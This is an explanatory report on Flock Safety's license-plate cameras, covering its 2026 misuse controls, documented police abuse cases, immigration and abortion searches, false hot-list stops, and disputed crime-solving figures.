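Langley's version is more plausible, since a feature that saved everything would defeat the purpose of the shorter default. He said detectives would use Evidence Mode in line with existing laws and policies, but did not give a maximum period or say who must approve a request. He also didn't say whether our detective could save reads from City A's cameras. If she could, those reads might be kept longer than City A chose.

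### What happens after the search

Audit Assistance scans the detective's searches for patterns that are unusual for her department. Flock released the tool in April 2026, at no extra charge, after police in Fairfax County, Virginia, helped test it, according to a company press release published in Police Magazine, *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance, Its Latest Trust & Compliance Tool* (2026). The tool compares searches with the agency's own "typical usage," so a burst of searches at 3 a.m. could be routine for a big city's night shift but very odd in a town with six officers.

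Besides repeated searches for one plate and bursts of late-night searches, the tool looks for searches by off-duty officers, according to the Post. Kantra (2026) reports in *Flock tightens rules on police use of its license plate cameras* that it also looks for officers who search for the same plate under several different case numbers. The software can detect this pattern only if officers enter case numbers, so Audit Assistance should have more data to check once codes are compulsory. Flock has refused to publish its full criteria, arguing that officers could use them to avoid detection.

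In the week of Flock's announcement, the sheriff's office in Bibb County, Georgia, arrested three former deputies accused of using the cameras to track people they had personal relationships with. Kantra reports that the sheriff credited Audit Assistance with uncovering the misuse.

Our detective's one burglary search would probably not trigger anything, and the log entry might well go unread. If she searched the same plate every night for two weeks, the software might notify the agency administrator in the Flock app. The administrator should then open the case file, check that the plate belongs in it and ask her about the searches. These steps aren't automatic, and Security Management notes that many of Flock's changes depend on departments having their own review process.

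An administrator who is busy, careless or friendly with the officer can ignore the notification, and the officer can keep searching. Proactive lockout is supposed to change that. When a user's searches meet Flock's criteria for abnormal behavior, the system will suspend the account until the administrator has reviewed the activity. If a department ignored the warning, the officer would be unable to use the system and would presumably complain.

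News reports disagreed about whether Flock had committed to the lockout. The Post described it on August 13 as one of several changes the company was "still considering." But Langley wrote in a post the same day, "we will institute proactive lockout." Rankin and Lauer, who had seen Flock's description of the changes before the announcement, also reported it as part of the plan. The Post may have been working from an earlier draft. Its caution had some basis, though, because Langley gave deadlines for case codes and Audit Assistance but none for the lockout.

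Langley also left some of the mechanics vague. Duffy describes a lockout whenever the system detects unusual searches, but Langley's phrase "defined criteria" would allow Flock to lock out only the worst cases and merely flag the others. The choice affects police as well as potential victims. A detective might have a good reason to search for one plate forty times in a night, and Langley mentioned an emergency bypass for case codes but none for a suspended account.

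The administrator decides when to restore access, and in some towns the administrator is the police chief. Flock is not requiring regular audits of the whole agency or supervision by an outside police force, but Langley told the Post he hoped mayors and city managers would push for one or the other.

### Outside testing, bug reports and public portals

Langley also announced measures against hackers. Flock had hired Bishop Fox, a security firm that attacks its clients' systems to find their weaknesses, and he promised to publish a summary of its findings and Flock's fixes in September. The work had little to do with the summer's scandal, since Flock Safety (2026) had announced it on February 2 and, in another post, called it "our regular annual penetration test." Such a test could show whether an outsider can break into the database, but it would not normally show whether a police officer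 is misusing authorized access, for example to look up his ex-wife.

Flock's new vulnerability-disclosure program lets independent researchers report security flaws to the company and receive public credit for finding them. Langley called it a "safe" way to report.

The public transparency portals remain voluntary, though Langley asked agencies without one to turn it on. About 1,500 agencies have one, which is between a fifth and a third of Flock's police customers, depending on which of the company's customer counts is right. Langley promoted the portals as a way to inform residents "in your agency's own words," so they are not an independent check on the agency.

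### What Flock had delivered by December 2026

Multi-factor authentication was already in effect when Langley announced it, and the seven-day default took effect with the announcement. Langley wrote about offense filtering in the present tense, as something cities could already use, but the Post reported that Flock "would begin" to offer it.

Case codes and Audit Assistance were both available in early December, but police departments did not have to use them for another few weeks. Until the deadline, a department that had left the case-code setting off could still let its officers search without a case code.

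At the start of August, Flock said about a quarter of agencies had turned on Audit Assistance, and by August 13 it said more than a third of customers had. If both figures refer to the same 7,000 agencies, about 600 turned it on around the time the scandal broke, which is plausible because the stalking cases gave police chiefs a good reason to do so. But the figures may come from different dates or count different customers. Either way, thousands of departments had yet to turn on the tool when Flock made it compulsory. The company does not appear to have published a newer figure.

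There was also no public sign by early December that Evidence Mode or proactive lockout had started. Langley's post now carries a second date, November 11, which may mean Flock revised it, but it still has Evidence Mode arriving "in the coming weeks" and the lockout at some point in the future. This is weak evidence, because companies often leave old announcements unchanged. Langley had told customers to expect updates as the changes rolled out, and Flock could have introduced both features without telling anyone else.

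Langley did promise to publish the Bishop Fox summary in September, but by early December it did not appear to be public.

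## Can the new controls prevent misuse?

The new controls will probably catch more of the officers who repeatedly look up the same person. They are much weaker against an occasional personal search with a believable case code. Nobody outside Flock has measured how much misuse Audit Assistance misses, so its overall effect is hard to judge.

### The evidence from Georgia

The best evidence for Flock's audit tools comes from Albany, Savannah and Bibb County, all in Georgia.

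An internal audit led the Albany, Georgia, police to ask the state to investigate five officers on June 25, 2026, about ten weeks after Flock released Audit Assistance. State agents arrested all five on July 6. Georgia Bureau of Investigation's *GBI Arrests Five Former Albany Police Department Officers for Misuse* (2026) lists between one and 11 counts of misusing license-plate data against each of them. Two days after the arrests, Flock called Albany the first publicly confirmed case in which Audit Assistance had helped identify alleged police misconduct. Co-founder Paige Todd blamed misconduct on people rather than technology in Flock Safety's *Flock’s Audit Assistance Surfaces License Plate Reader Misuse in Albany, Georgia* (2026).

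The Savannah Police Department opened its investigation on July 27 and fired six employees. State agents arrested four of them on August 21, according to the Georgia Bureau of Investigation's *GBI Arrests Four Former Savannah Police Department Employees for Misuse* (2026). "The safeguards worked," Mayor Van Johnson wrote.

In Bibb County, the sheriff's office said that "Flock's internal auditing algorithm" had flagged three queries. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that the office cut off three deputies' access to the system during the investigation and arrested them the following week on charges that included stalking, and that all three resigned.

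Bibb County is the clearest of these cases, because the sheriff's office itself credited the algorithm. In Albany, Flock credited Audit Assistance, but state investigators mentioned only an internal audit. Savannah's police credited both the tool and their own auditing, so it is hard to know how much the tool contributed.

Still, this is decent evidence that the tool can find misuse. The departments had audit logs before April and apparently hadn't caught these people. One of the Albany officers faces a single count, which suggests that audits can find small-scale misuse too, although one count might cover several searches. Publicity may explain part of the change, since departments across Georgia were checking their logs more closely that summer.

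These cases can't show how many officers the tool missed. As the ACLU said in its response to the August changes, nobody can tell whether Flock catches "95 percent of violators or 5 percent" without knowing how many officers misuse the system.

The Savannah arrests don't show that Audit Assistance prevents misuse, because the searches had already happened. State investigators have not disclosed how long the misuse lasted before the audit flagged it, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *4 former Savannah police employees arrested for misusing Flock cameras*. The Georgia Bureau of Investigation (2026) announced that a dispatch supervisor in Conyers, Georgia, allegedly made more than 30 personal searches between April and July before an internal audit led to her arrest. In Haines City, Florida, an officer allegedly kept looking up his estranged wife's car until June 30, more than two months after Audit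 Assistance became available. The Conyers and Haines City cases don't prove that the tool failed, since the departments may not have turned it on.

### Four kinds of misuse

The table tests the new controls against four patterns from the known cases. It assumes that proactive lockout works as Flock has described it.

| Pattern | Controls most likely to help | How the officer could still get away with it |
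|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of searches by a chief who is also the administrator | Audit Assistance and lockout | The warning goes to him, and he may be able to restore his own access |
| Thousands of searches by an ordinary officer | Audit Assistance and lockout | The administrator ignores the warning or accepts a false excuse |
| Searches under a colleague's log-in | Multi-factor authentication and Audit Assistance | The colleague helps him log in or leaves an account open |
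| One curiosity search with a plausible case code | None, unless someone happens to check the case file | The search looks like ordinary police work |

The controls should help most with misuse by ordinary officers. Sergio Rodriguez, an officer in Katy, Texas, allegedly searched for his former partner more than 2,000 times in 11 months, or about six times a day, according to the Institute for Justice. Software designed to detect repeated searches would very likely catch that.

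Case codes would make such a campaign harder to hide. If an officer enters the same code every time, one case will have thousands of searches for one plate. If he keeps changing the code, his searches will match one of the patterns that Flock's tool is known to look for.

A chief could make just as many searches with less risk. Flock said in its launch release, published in Police Magazine, that Audit Assistance would send unusual activity to "system administrators or command staff." In a small town, the chief can be both. The tool also compares searches with the agency's typical usage, and a chief who runs dozens of personal searches a week in a small department may account for much of that usage. Flock may correct for this, but it hasn't said so. Flock could also send warnings about a chief to someone outside the department, such as the city manager.

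Multi-factor authentication makes it harder to use a colleague's account secretly, because a password alone is no longer enough. It won't stop colleagues from willingly sharing access, though an investigation can still expose this afterwards, as Savannah's did.

Georgia authorities charged Anna Altobello, a secretary at the Echols County Sheriff's Office, with misusing the office's Flock accounts to look up people she knew. Have I Been Flocked's *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse* describes an account that the site links to her. The account was used for 691 searches, 205 of them for one plate. The site's software marked the account as possibly shared, apparently because of when the searches took place. Flock has fuller records and should be able to run the same check.

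A single search made out of curiosity is the hardest misuse to catch. Dustin Bozzo, a patrolman in Alpharetta, Georgia, allegedly searched 56 times in three months for the plate of a former partner who also worked for the police. He nearly always chose "Wanted Person" or "Traffic Infraction" from the menu of reasons because it was "just a quick keystroke," according to an internal report obtained by the technology magazine WIRED. Entering a case code takes more effort, but officers have access to plenty of real ones. The Utah detective who looked up a girlfriend's estranged husband entered the number of a closed case.

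If Bozzo had searched once, under a real case number, only a comparison with the case file would have exposed him. A random audit as small as Alameda's would have had about a one in a thousand chance of including that search.

### What a shorter retention period does

Seven-day retention limits how far back an officer can trace someone's movements. If he looks up his ex-wife's car for the first time today, he can see where cameras recorded it in the past week, but not where they recorded it three weeks ago. EFF (2026) calls this the most consequential of the August changes. Agencies can choose a longer period, but EFF notes that Flock has charged some of them for it, and some cities may not want to pay. The ACLU thinks the change may be a step in the right direction, but recommends keeping data for only 48 hours.

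Deleting plate reads sooner barely hinders an officer who searches every day, because each search gives him the latest reads and he can take a screenshot before Flock deletes them. Michael Steffman, the Braselton police chief, averaged roughly three searches every two days, so even the ACLU's 48-hour limit would barely have hindered him.

The shorter period does force a patient stalker to search more often. To see every plate read of a car, he would need about 12 searches a year under a 30-day period and 52 under a seven-day period, so an auditor would have about four times as many chances to notice him.

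How long data is kept matters even less to an officer who adds a plate to a hot list and gets live alerts. Langley said searches would require case codes but did not mention hot lists. If officers can still add a plate without a code, they can easily get around the rule to follow a car in real time.

### False alarms

A tool that flags unusual searches will sometimes flag honest officers. Flock has not published a false-alarm rate, so the numbers below are hypothetical.

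About 140,000 people use Flock each month, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. If the tool wrongly flagged 1% of them every month, administrators would face 1,400 needless reviews. Spread across 7,000 police agencies, that averages one review per agency every five months. A big-city department with 2,000 users would get 20 a month, which is manageable if each takes half an hour.

The more serious problem is that most of the warnings would be wrong. If 140 users misused the system in a given month and the tool caught all of them, administrators would receive 1,540 warnings, and only one in 11 would involve real misuse. If the tool caught half of those users, one warning in 21 would. The average department would go years without a genuine case, and an administrator who had seen only false alarms might stop opening the case files.

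Something like this may already have happened on a small scale. Police in McDonough, Georgia, reviewed 32 flagged searches and decided all were legitimate. They may have been right, but outsiders can't tell whether the flags were false alarms or the review was too lenient.

Proactive lockout makes false alarms more harmful. In the same example, Flock would wrongly suspend 1,400 people a month, some in the middle of urgent cases. Flock could avoid this by locking out only users with extremely unusual searches, but then more real offenders would keep their access until an administrator acted.

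### Flock's secret criteria

Flock told The Washington Post that publishing its criteria would help bad actors avoid detection, and this argument has some merit. If officers knew that the tool flagged ten searches for one plate in a week, an officer who was stalking someone could avoid being flagged by stopping at nine.

But Flock has already revealed several of the patterns it looks for, including bursts of late-night searches and repeated searches for the same plate, so officers who have read the news know roughly what to avoid. The argument for secrecy also applies only to the criteria, and Flock could publish how often the tool is right without revealing them. The ACLU wants an independent evaluator to test the tool, and Flock could share the criteria with that evaluator in confidence.

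Flock keeps audit-log entries permanently, so an evaluator could run Audit Assistance on the old searches of officers whom victims or reporters exposed. This would show how many of those officers the tool would have flagged, and after how many searches. The test would probably overstate how well the tool catches misuse, since the known offenders are likely to be the careless ones, but it would still be much better evidence than a list of arrests. The evaluator could also estimate the false-alarm rate by running the tool on a random sample of other users' searches and checking the flagged ones against case files.

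Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project recommends "a healthy dose of skepticism" because Audit Assistance relies on artificial intelligence to find suspicious conduct. Until there is evidence that it works, he says, it shouldn't replace audits by people. The tool does send its warnings to a person, though, and departments can still do their own audits. Savannah's police have added weekly ones. A less careful department might treat a month without warnings as proof that nobody misused the system.

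### What critics and police experts think of the changes

The ACLU doubts that mandatory case codes will do much to prevent misuse. Officers easily got around Flock's earlier checks on their stated reasons, and the ACLU asks why making an ineffective measure mandatory would improve it. But a reviewer can look up a case code, which makes it better than a typed reason. The ACLU's Jay Stanley told The Washington Post before the announcement that every search should require a code. He said this could "make lying harder and detection easier," at least in a department "well-managed enough to care." The two views are compatible if a code's value depends on whether anyone checks it.

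The Electronic Frontier Foundation's main worry is that Flock could reverse the changes if police customers began to leave for another vendor. It says "Nothing" would stop the company. Reversing them would, however, hurt Flock's effort to keep cities that distrust it. Duffy reports that Langley told CNN he wants states to require audits and misuse detection for all police technology, which would remove much of the incentive for police to switch. But no such requirement covers the whole country, so the foundation is right that the controls depend largely on one company's policy.

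Isaacs agrees that the law should require safeguards like these. He called the changes "welcome" but said it was "completely backward" to rely on Flock for them.

The Institute for Justice (2026) doubts that departments have the staff to review their logs. Robert Frommer, one of its lawyers, says its lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, showed that audits can't be effective when the people responsible for them are understaffed. Audit Assistance partly addresses this problem by giving administrators a short list of suspicious searches to review, but someone still has to investigate each one properly, and Flock isn't paying for that work.

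Frommer's colleague Michael Soyfer objects that Flock's announcement never mentions warrants. A warrant requirement would at least address a single search made out of curiosity, since the officer would have to persuade a judge first. A Flock spokesman told The Washington Post that the company isn't "capable or responsible for mandating a warrant." Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Virginia, argues that waiting for a warrant could delay the response to an active threat. His objection is weaker when police are investigating something like last week's burglary.

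Fradella (2026) argues in *The Trouble with Flock Cameras is the Surveillance System's Architecture* that the problem lies in the system's design as well as in the officers who abuse it. On that view, most of the August changes don't address the design problem, because they regulate searches but leave the cameras recording every driver. Flock's defenders could reply that police can't look up a car's past movements unless the cameras recorded the car before anyone suspected its driver.

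Experts on police policy were somewhat more positive. Chuck Wexler, who heads the Police Executive Research Forum, thinks a balance between privacy and effective policing is possible but "more likely to come from department policy than company changes," Rankin and Lauer report. This is hard to accept entirely, because many departments left the optional controls off, whereas Flock can impose a rule on thousands of agencies at once. But Wexler is right about what happens after the software flags an officer, because only a department can discipline that officer.

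Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, called the changes "better than the opposite" and said access to the data needs judicial checks at a minimum. He also suggested to Security Management that police who break the rules should lose the technology. This would give chiefs a strong reason to prevent misuse, but also a reason not to look for it. The rule would work better if it spared departments that found and reported their own offenders.

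### Do officers expect anyone to check?

Eric Atstupenas, the Massachusetts police chiefs' lawyer, believes the certainty of review deters officers more than the severity of punishment. He says an officer who knows that someone reads the logs behaves differently from one who only knows that the logs exist.

Langley made much the same point about crime in general in his April TED Talk, calling "the certainty of being caught" a greater deterrent than severe punishment, according to the police news site Police1. But in the same talk, he said that a Georgia police chief who had tracked a former partner, in a case resembling Steffman's, "was going to do this, one way or another."

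Steffman's searches suggest otherwise, since they stopped in the month his former girlfriend told a court about the tracking. That could be a coincidence, but it looks as though he was able to stop once he thought someone might check.

Reviews won't deter misuse for long if they never lead to punishment. Gary Taylor became sheriff of Jerome County, Idaho, after his predecessor left office without facing charges for searching for his wife's car. If a sheriff who abused the system suffers no consequences, Taylor asked, "what's to deter other people from doing the same thing?"

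Random checks would make review more certain without relying on Flock's software. Suppose a department compared a random 5% of its searches with the case files. If an officer made one personal search, the chance that a reviewer would examine it would be 5%. If the officer made 50, the chance that a reviewer would examine at least one would be about 92%. A department that runs 10,000 searches a year would need to check about ten a week.

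## What complaints go beyond officers' personal searches?

Some of the most serious complaints about Flock involve officers who were doing their jobs. Police have searched the network on behalf of immigration agents, to find a woman who had an abortion, and in connection with protests. Other complaints come from drivers whom police stopped, often with guns drawn, because a camera misread a plate or a hot list contained a mistake.

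### Immigration searches and federal access

In May 2025, 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reported that local police around the country were searching Flock's network on ICE's behalf. ICE had no contract with Flock at the time, but an agent without a log-in could ask a local officer to look up a plate. The searches became known because officers had typed reasons such as "ICE" or "immigration."

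The Barbed Wire (2025) reported that more than 83% of Texas agencies' Flock searches that year were for immigration. But it counted only 216 searches, and those not for immigration all involved federal agencies too, so these were probably not all of the state's searches. Some of the agencies also denied doing immigration enforcement, despite the entries in their logs.

Records from Washington State show more clearly how federal agents got the data. UWCHR's *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a report from the University of Washington's Center for Human Rights, describes three routes:

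- **Front door:** a police agency shares its cameras directly with the Border Patrol. At least eight Washington agencies did so at some point in 2025.
- **Back door:** the Border Patrol searches cameras whose owners never explicitly gave it access. This happened to at least ten police departments between May and August 2025.
- **Side door:** a local officer runs the search for a federal agent. On May 23, 2025, someone at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office ran two searches across 89 networks and gave "ICE" as the reason.

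Washington law bars police from using local resources for civil immigration enforcement, and UWCHR concluded that the Yakima County searches almost certainly broke that law. The Border Patrol's searches are harder to classify. Its agents sometimes entered "immigration" or a crime such as narcotics trafficking as the reason for a search, but they also entered "investigation" and "targeting," which don't show whether the search was for immigration enforcement.

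The researchers couldn't determine how federal agents got this back-door access. The ten departments may have turned on National Lookup without realizing that it would give the agents access, or Flock may have granted it itself. Flock's settings were little help in finding out which. Renton's police department had a list of 91 organizations that shared cameras with it, but its officers' searches covered as many as 6,511 networks.

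By the time the report appeared, Flock had admitted part of the problem. Langley (2025) wrote in *Ensuring Local Compliance* on August 25 that the company had run "limited pilots" with Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, and Homeland Security Investigations, which is part of ICE. He said the pilots were meant to combat human trafficking and fentanyl distribution. He conceded that some of Flock's public statements had "inadvertently provided inaccurate information," but did not specify which ones. He also conceded that Flock had not created separate permissions for federal users. The company had paused the pilots the week before, and it promised to label federal users clearly and keep them out of statewide and nationwide lookups.

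"Limited" understates what Customs and Border Protection could do. It regularly searched more than 80,000 cameras, about as many as Flock said it had at the time, according to police data described in 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide*. Langley's list of agencies was also incomplete. In September, Flock told Senator Ron Wyden's office that it had also given access to the Secret Service and the Naval Criminal Investigative Service, according to *ICE, Secret Service, Navy All Had Access to Flock's Nationwide Network*, a repost of another 404 Media article.

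Pausing the pilots did not stop other agencies from running searches for immigration enforcement. 404 Media found that officers of Florida's Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission have run dozens of searches for ICE. In Kettering, Ohio, the police chief had vowed that nobody would use the city's cameras for immigration enforcement, but the Institute for Justice lists 184 immigration-related searches of them in January 2026 alone.

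In many states, though, police may legally help ICE. An officer there can follow his own department's rules when he searches Kettering's cameras and still break Kettering's promise to its residents. He has no reason to hide the search, and his supervisor has no reason to discipline him.

### The Texas abortion search

On May 9, 2025, a sergeant at the Johnson County Sheriff's Office in Texas searched twice for a woman who had ended her pregnancy with medication. The first search covered a week of license-plate reads from 17,684 cameras. The second covered a month of reads from 83,345 cameras, including some in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal. The stated reason for both searches was "had an abortion, search for female."

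Sheriff Adam King told 404 Media that the woman's family feared she would bleed to death and that deputies wanted to get her to a hospital. 404 Media's *Police Said They Surveilled Woman Who Had an Abortion for Her 'Safety.'* reports that Flock repeated this defense, saying that deputies were looking for a missing person and that she "was never under criminal investigation."

Records that EFF obtained in October 2025 contradict much of this. The woman's partner called the sheriff's office about two weeks after the abortion, which makes a bleeding emergency unlikely. Deputies opened a "death investigation" of a "non-viable fetus" and collected the partner's photographs and the envelope the medication came in. They also asked the district attorney's office whether they could charge her, and prosecutors said Texas law did not allow it.

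The sergeant gave a different account, writing that deputies had told him about a large amount of blood and that he worried the partner had hurt the woman and her children. He may have been sincere, but he wrote the report on June 5, after the search had become national news, and he did not explain why he had entered an abortion as his reason for searching. The lead detective, who went to the house, did not mention finding blood.

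A week after the search, the woman came to the sheriff's office to report that her partner had choked her and put a gun to her head. Deputies thought she had come to talk about the abortion, so they interviewed her about it and read her text messages before they learned why she was there. Prosecutors later charged the partner over the alleged assault.

The sergeant's motive remains uncertain, but Flock was wrong to say that the woman was never under investigation. Langley had told Forbes that the search showed "everything's working as it should be." In one sense he was right. An authorized officer entered a reason and a real case number, and the software searched most of the country, as it was designed to do.

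### Protesters, critics and non-criminal matters

EFF also collected search logs that mention protests. 404 Media reported that as many as 50 federal, state and local agencies used Flock over about a year during protests, including the "No Kings" demonstrations against President Trump. The Institute for Justice says there were hundreds of these searches between December 2024 and October 2025.

These counts rely on the reasons officers entered for their searches. A search labeled with the name of a protest might have been for someone who attended it, or for someone who hit another person with a car there. The logs therefore show that police used the cameras in connection with protests, but not how often they tracked people simply for taking part.

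In a less ambiguous case from April 2025, a police analyst and an officer in Akron, Ohio, tracked a prominent activist who had criticized the police. The reason they entered, "activist recording," is not a crime, and the search violated department policy. In Waukesha County, Wisconsin, several deputies searched more than 100 times for the car of Napoleon Jones, allegedly in retaliation for a complaint he had filed against one of them. Police in Lenexa, Kansas, allegedly tracked a writer who had published a column critical of them, though the institute does not identify the company that made those cameras.

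Police don't always need to be investigating a crime to search plate-reader data. The Los Angeles Police Department's policy permits searches for "non-criminal investigations," civil investigations and "situational awareness operations," according to the LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026). Minnesota limits the data to criminal cases, but the institute says out-of-state agencies searched cameras in the Twin Cities suburbs for civil immigration enforcement.

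### How a bad record becomes an armed stop

Police in Minnesota surrounded Joel Feder, a car journalist who had done nothing to attract attention except drive a Range Rover with an unusual license plate. *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over ‘Stolen’ Plates* (Feder, 2026) describes how it happened.

A plate from another of Jaguar Land Rover's cars, New Jersey 34 03 DTM, had gone missing during a photo shoot in Los Angeles. Someone entered it in the police records as 34 DTM, leaving out the two small digits. Jalopnik's *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras* reports that the entry also listed the plate as stolen when it was only lost. The entry then went into the FBI's national database, which Flock's competitors also use.

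Feder's plate was 34 10 DTM. Flock's cameras in Minnesota matched it to the faulty entry and alerted the police in Plymouth, who followed him for days but kept losing him because he parked in a garage. On a Sunday in June 2026, a camera detected the car turning into a Kohl's parking lot. Officers waited for Feder and his wife to return, then boxed them in with four police cars. The officers had their hands on their guns as they ordered the couple out, and a drone flew overhead. Sorting out the mistake took about an hour.

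The same entry could match any of the company's cars with a similar plate. An officer told Feder that cameras were tracking four other such cars around Minnesota that week. Another journalist wrote in Pickup Truck Talk's *Flock Camera AI Screw-Up Led to My 90-Minute Police Traffic Stop* (2026) that police in Nebraska held him for 90 minutes over a different Range Rover.

Flock told Feder that its system had worked "correctly" because police had told it to look for 34 DTM. That explanation is incomplete, because the plate on his car wasn't 34 DTM. The police could also have caught the error, since the small "10" was clearly visible in the Flock photograph an officer showed him.

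A hot list can also be out of date. In California, a stolen car stays on the state's list until the agency that entered it takes it off. If the owner gets the car back and nobody updates the list, cameras will keep flagging it as stolen when the owner drives it. Officers often respond to such alerts with what Los Angeles police call a "high-risk" stop, in which they call for backup and air support and order the driver out.

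In August and September 2025, Los Angeles officers confirmed 161 alerts as accurate plate matches and then learned that the cars weren't stolen. Over the same two months, alerts led them to recover stolen vehicles 337 times. So the car wasn't stolen in about a third of the cases where officers followed up an alert and established its status. These alerts came from Axon cameras inside police cars, so they are evidence about the quality of the hot lists but not about Flock's cameras. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* treats all 161 as traffic stops, but the LAPD Office of the Inspector General counted alerts, and officers may have cleared some of the cars without stopping them. The department blamed other agencies and owners for delays in clearing plates from the lists.

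The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026) covers 27 cases since 2018 in which stationary plate readers, most of them Flock's, contributed to a mistake. In nearly two-thirds, officers pointed guns at innocent people. Machine errors accounted for about one-third of the mistakes. In Toledo, Ohio, for example, a Flock camera misread a "7" as a "2," and officers held the driver at gunpoint, set a dog on him and jailed him for several hours. In the remaining cases, officers had entered the wrong information or misunderstood the system's results. San Diego police looking for a red Alfa Romeo arrested three people in a different one that had been five miles from the crime. One of them spent nearly a month in jail.

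The institute's list had grown to 37 incidents by the autumn, but it can't show how often these stops happen.

### Fewer than nine errors per million alerts

In his August 2026 announcement, Langley wrote that Flock's safeguards result in "fewer than 9 human-reported errors for every 1 million alerts." Security Management tried to verify the figure but could not.

Flock counts only "human-reported" errors, meaning those that somebody notices and reports to the company. An officer who sees that an alert is wrong and drives on may not report it. Flock may also leave out mistakes it attributes to police records. If it considers Feder's alert correct, it might not count his stop as an error.

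Police in Roseville, California, analyzed 1,427 Flock alerts and found that 71%, or about 1,000, came from misread plates, according to Carscoops (2026), which cites records obtained by Business Insider. At Flock's rate, it would take more than 110 million alerts to produce that many errors.

The Roseville alerts date from a two-year period that began around January 2023, and Flock's engineers worked on the problem, so its cameras may read plates better now. Roseville may also be unusual, because one resident's plate kept setting off false alerts when the cameras read an 8 as a 9. But unless alerts in the other cities are almost always right, Flock's figure can't be the share of alerts that are wrong.

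A very accurate camera can still produce mostly false alerts because so few passing cars are wanted. If a million cars pass, ten of them are on a hot list, and the camera misreads 20 others as listed plates, it will send 30 alerts, and two-thirds will be wrong. Misreads are common enough for this to matter. According to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras Are Going To Get Drivers Killed*, Flock's accuracy claims range from 93% to 99%, which at 20 billion reads a month means between 200 million and 1.4 billion errors. Nearly all are harmless because the wrong number doesn't match anything on a list.

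Officers also can't report errors in alerts they never look at. Oakland's Flock cameras produced more than 1.09 million hot-list alerts in 2025, so many that police left some stolen-vehicle alerts switched off, according to Guessing Headlights' *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts*. By Flock's figure, people in Oakland should have reported no more than about ten errors all year, but the count could be that low because nobody was checking the alerts.

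Flock alerts have also led police to stop drivers by mistake. In Oak Park, Illinois, at least a third of the stops prompted by a Flock alert in a typical reporting period ended with police releasing the driver because of a data problem, according to the Institute for Justice. Oak Park published reports on these stops until it dropped Flock in 2025. The institute found no other place that regularly publishes such reports.

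Careful police work can prevent a false alert from leading to a mistaken stop. The Roseville Police Department says it never uses an alert as the sole justification for a stop, and Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* reports that Roseville officers have not pulled anyone over based only on a false scan. Roseville therefore avoided the armed stops that occurred in places with far fewer known errors, despite its very high error rate.

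### Why the August controls don't settle these complaints

Flock designed most of its new controls to catch officers who are hiding something from their departments, but the Texas sergeant wasn't hiding anything from his. He entered a real case number, so a case-code requirement would not have stopped him. Audit Assistance probably wouldn't flag two searches for one plate in a day as abnormal, or another immigration search in a department that regularly helps ICE. A seven-day retention period would at least have prevented him from searching a month of the woman's movements.

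Offense filtering comes closest to addressing the immigration complaints. It lets a city choose which types of crime outside police may search its cameras for. If Kettering blocked immigration searches and outside officers labeled their searches honestly, the city could keep its police chief's promise. It could also share its cameras for some purposes, rather than for all or none.

But an officer helping a federal agent could presumably get around the filter by picking a different offense from the menu. The Texas search might have passed without any dishonesty, because deputies had opened a death investigation and the sergeant could have chosen homicide, which few cities would block. Someone looking for a protester could choose vandalism or assault.

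A city's own officers can also still search its cameras on ICE's behalf, as someone in Yakima County did. Flock's description of the filter doesn't suggest that it covers hot-list alerts either. The Institute for Justice, citing an EFF investigation, says police in Sparks, Nevada, receive ICE's alerts for "immigration violation" even though department policy forbids using Flock for immigration enforcement.

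None of these controls, including multi-factor authentication and case codes, would have helped Feder, because nobody misused the system to find him. Someone in California had typed a plate number wrong. Preventing stops like his would take other measures, such as rejecting incomplete plate numbers, removing old entries from hot lists and making officers compare the whole plate with the original report before they stop a car.

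## How much do the cameras help solve crime?

Flock's cameras have helped police solve serious crimes, and the best study so far suggests they modestly reduce car theft. The company's claim about a million solved crimes a year is much weaker, because it relies on police departments' own estimates and includes unsolved investigations.

### The cases police point to

Witnesses often remember a car but not its plate. On the podcast Cheeky Pint, Langley recalled that after someone stole a gun from a car in his neighborhood, the police had no lead and did little. In most major cities, he said, a crime in which nobody is hurt "goes to the bottom of the list." A plate number gives an officer an easy place to start.

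Speed matters most in an abduction. Police1's *TED2026* (2026) reproduces the prepared text of Langley's April talk, which opens with an 11-year-old girl who vanished overnight from her grandmother's house in Tennessee. In his account, a detective found no note or sign of forced entry. He searched a nearby Flock camera, got one matching plate, and learned that the car belonged to a registered sex offender and was heading south. He stopped the car at the last intersection in his jurisdiction and found the girl tied up in the back.

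In the search for the Brown University gunman in December 2025, Providence police used Flock to find the plate number of a gray Nissan from a description of the car. Duffy reported in *The tech firm that helped police find the Brown shooting suspect* that Flock also switched on AI features outside the city's contract, including one that can recognize a car after someone changes its plates. The search is a strong case for the cameras, since police might have taken much longer without them. But it also depended on a tip about the car, and police say the gunman killed an MIT professor days after the Brown attack.

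Finding stolen cars is a more routine use of the cameras. Police in Eugene, Oregon, recovered them in an average of 15.3 hours while using plate readers in 2025, down from nearly 50 hours in 2024, according to Right Now Oregon's *Eugene Police say license plate readers cut stolen car recovery times* (2025). That is a drop of about 70 percent. The department described it as 30 percent faster, but 15.3 hours is about 30 percent *of* the old average.

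### What counts as "assisted"?

Langley wrote in August that Flock assists police in "more than one million crimes solved annually." The number comes from a customer survey described in Flock Safety's *How Effective Is Flock* (2026). Nearly 700 police agencies answered questions about 2025, and 307 of them estimated what share of their solved cases had involved Flock. The company weighted those estimates using FBI crime data, arrived at about 20%, and extrapolated to all its customers.

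The survey write-up says that Flock "supported" a million "investigations and incidents," and calls its figures "directional estimates," but Flock's CEO, Langley, described these as solved crimes. Flock reached the million by also counting cases in which police only searched the system, help given to other departments, and drone flights. For a fifth of solved cases to equal a million, Flock's customers would have had to solve five million, and Flock doesn't say they did. *Flock's CEO claims its tech "solved" 1 million crimes last year* (CBS News, 2026) makes this objection.

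The 20% is also uncertain because departments that like Flock may have been more willing to fill in its survey. The company checked that respondents matched its customers in population size, but that wouldn't show whether they liked Flock more than other customers did.

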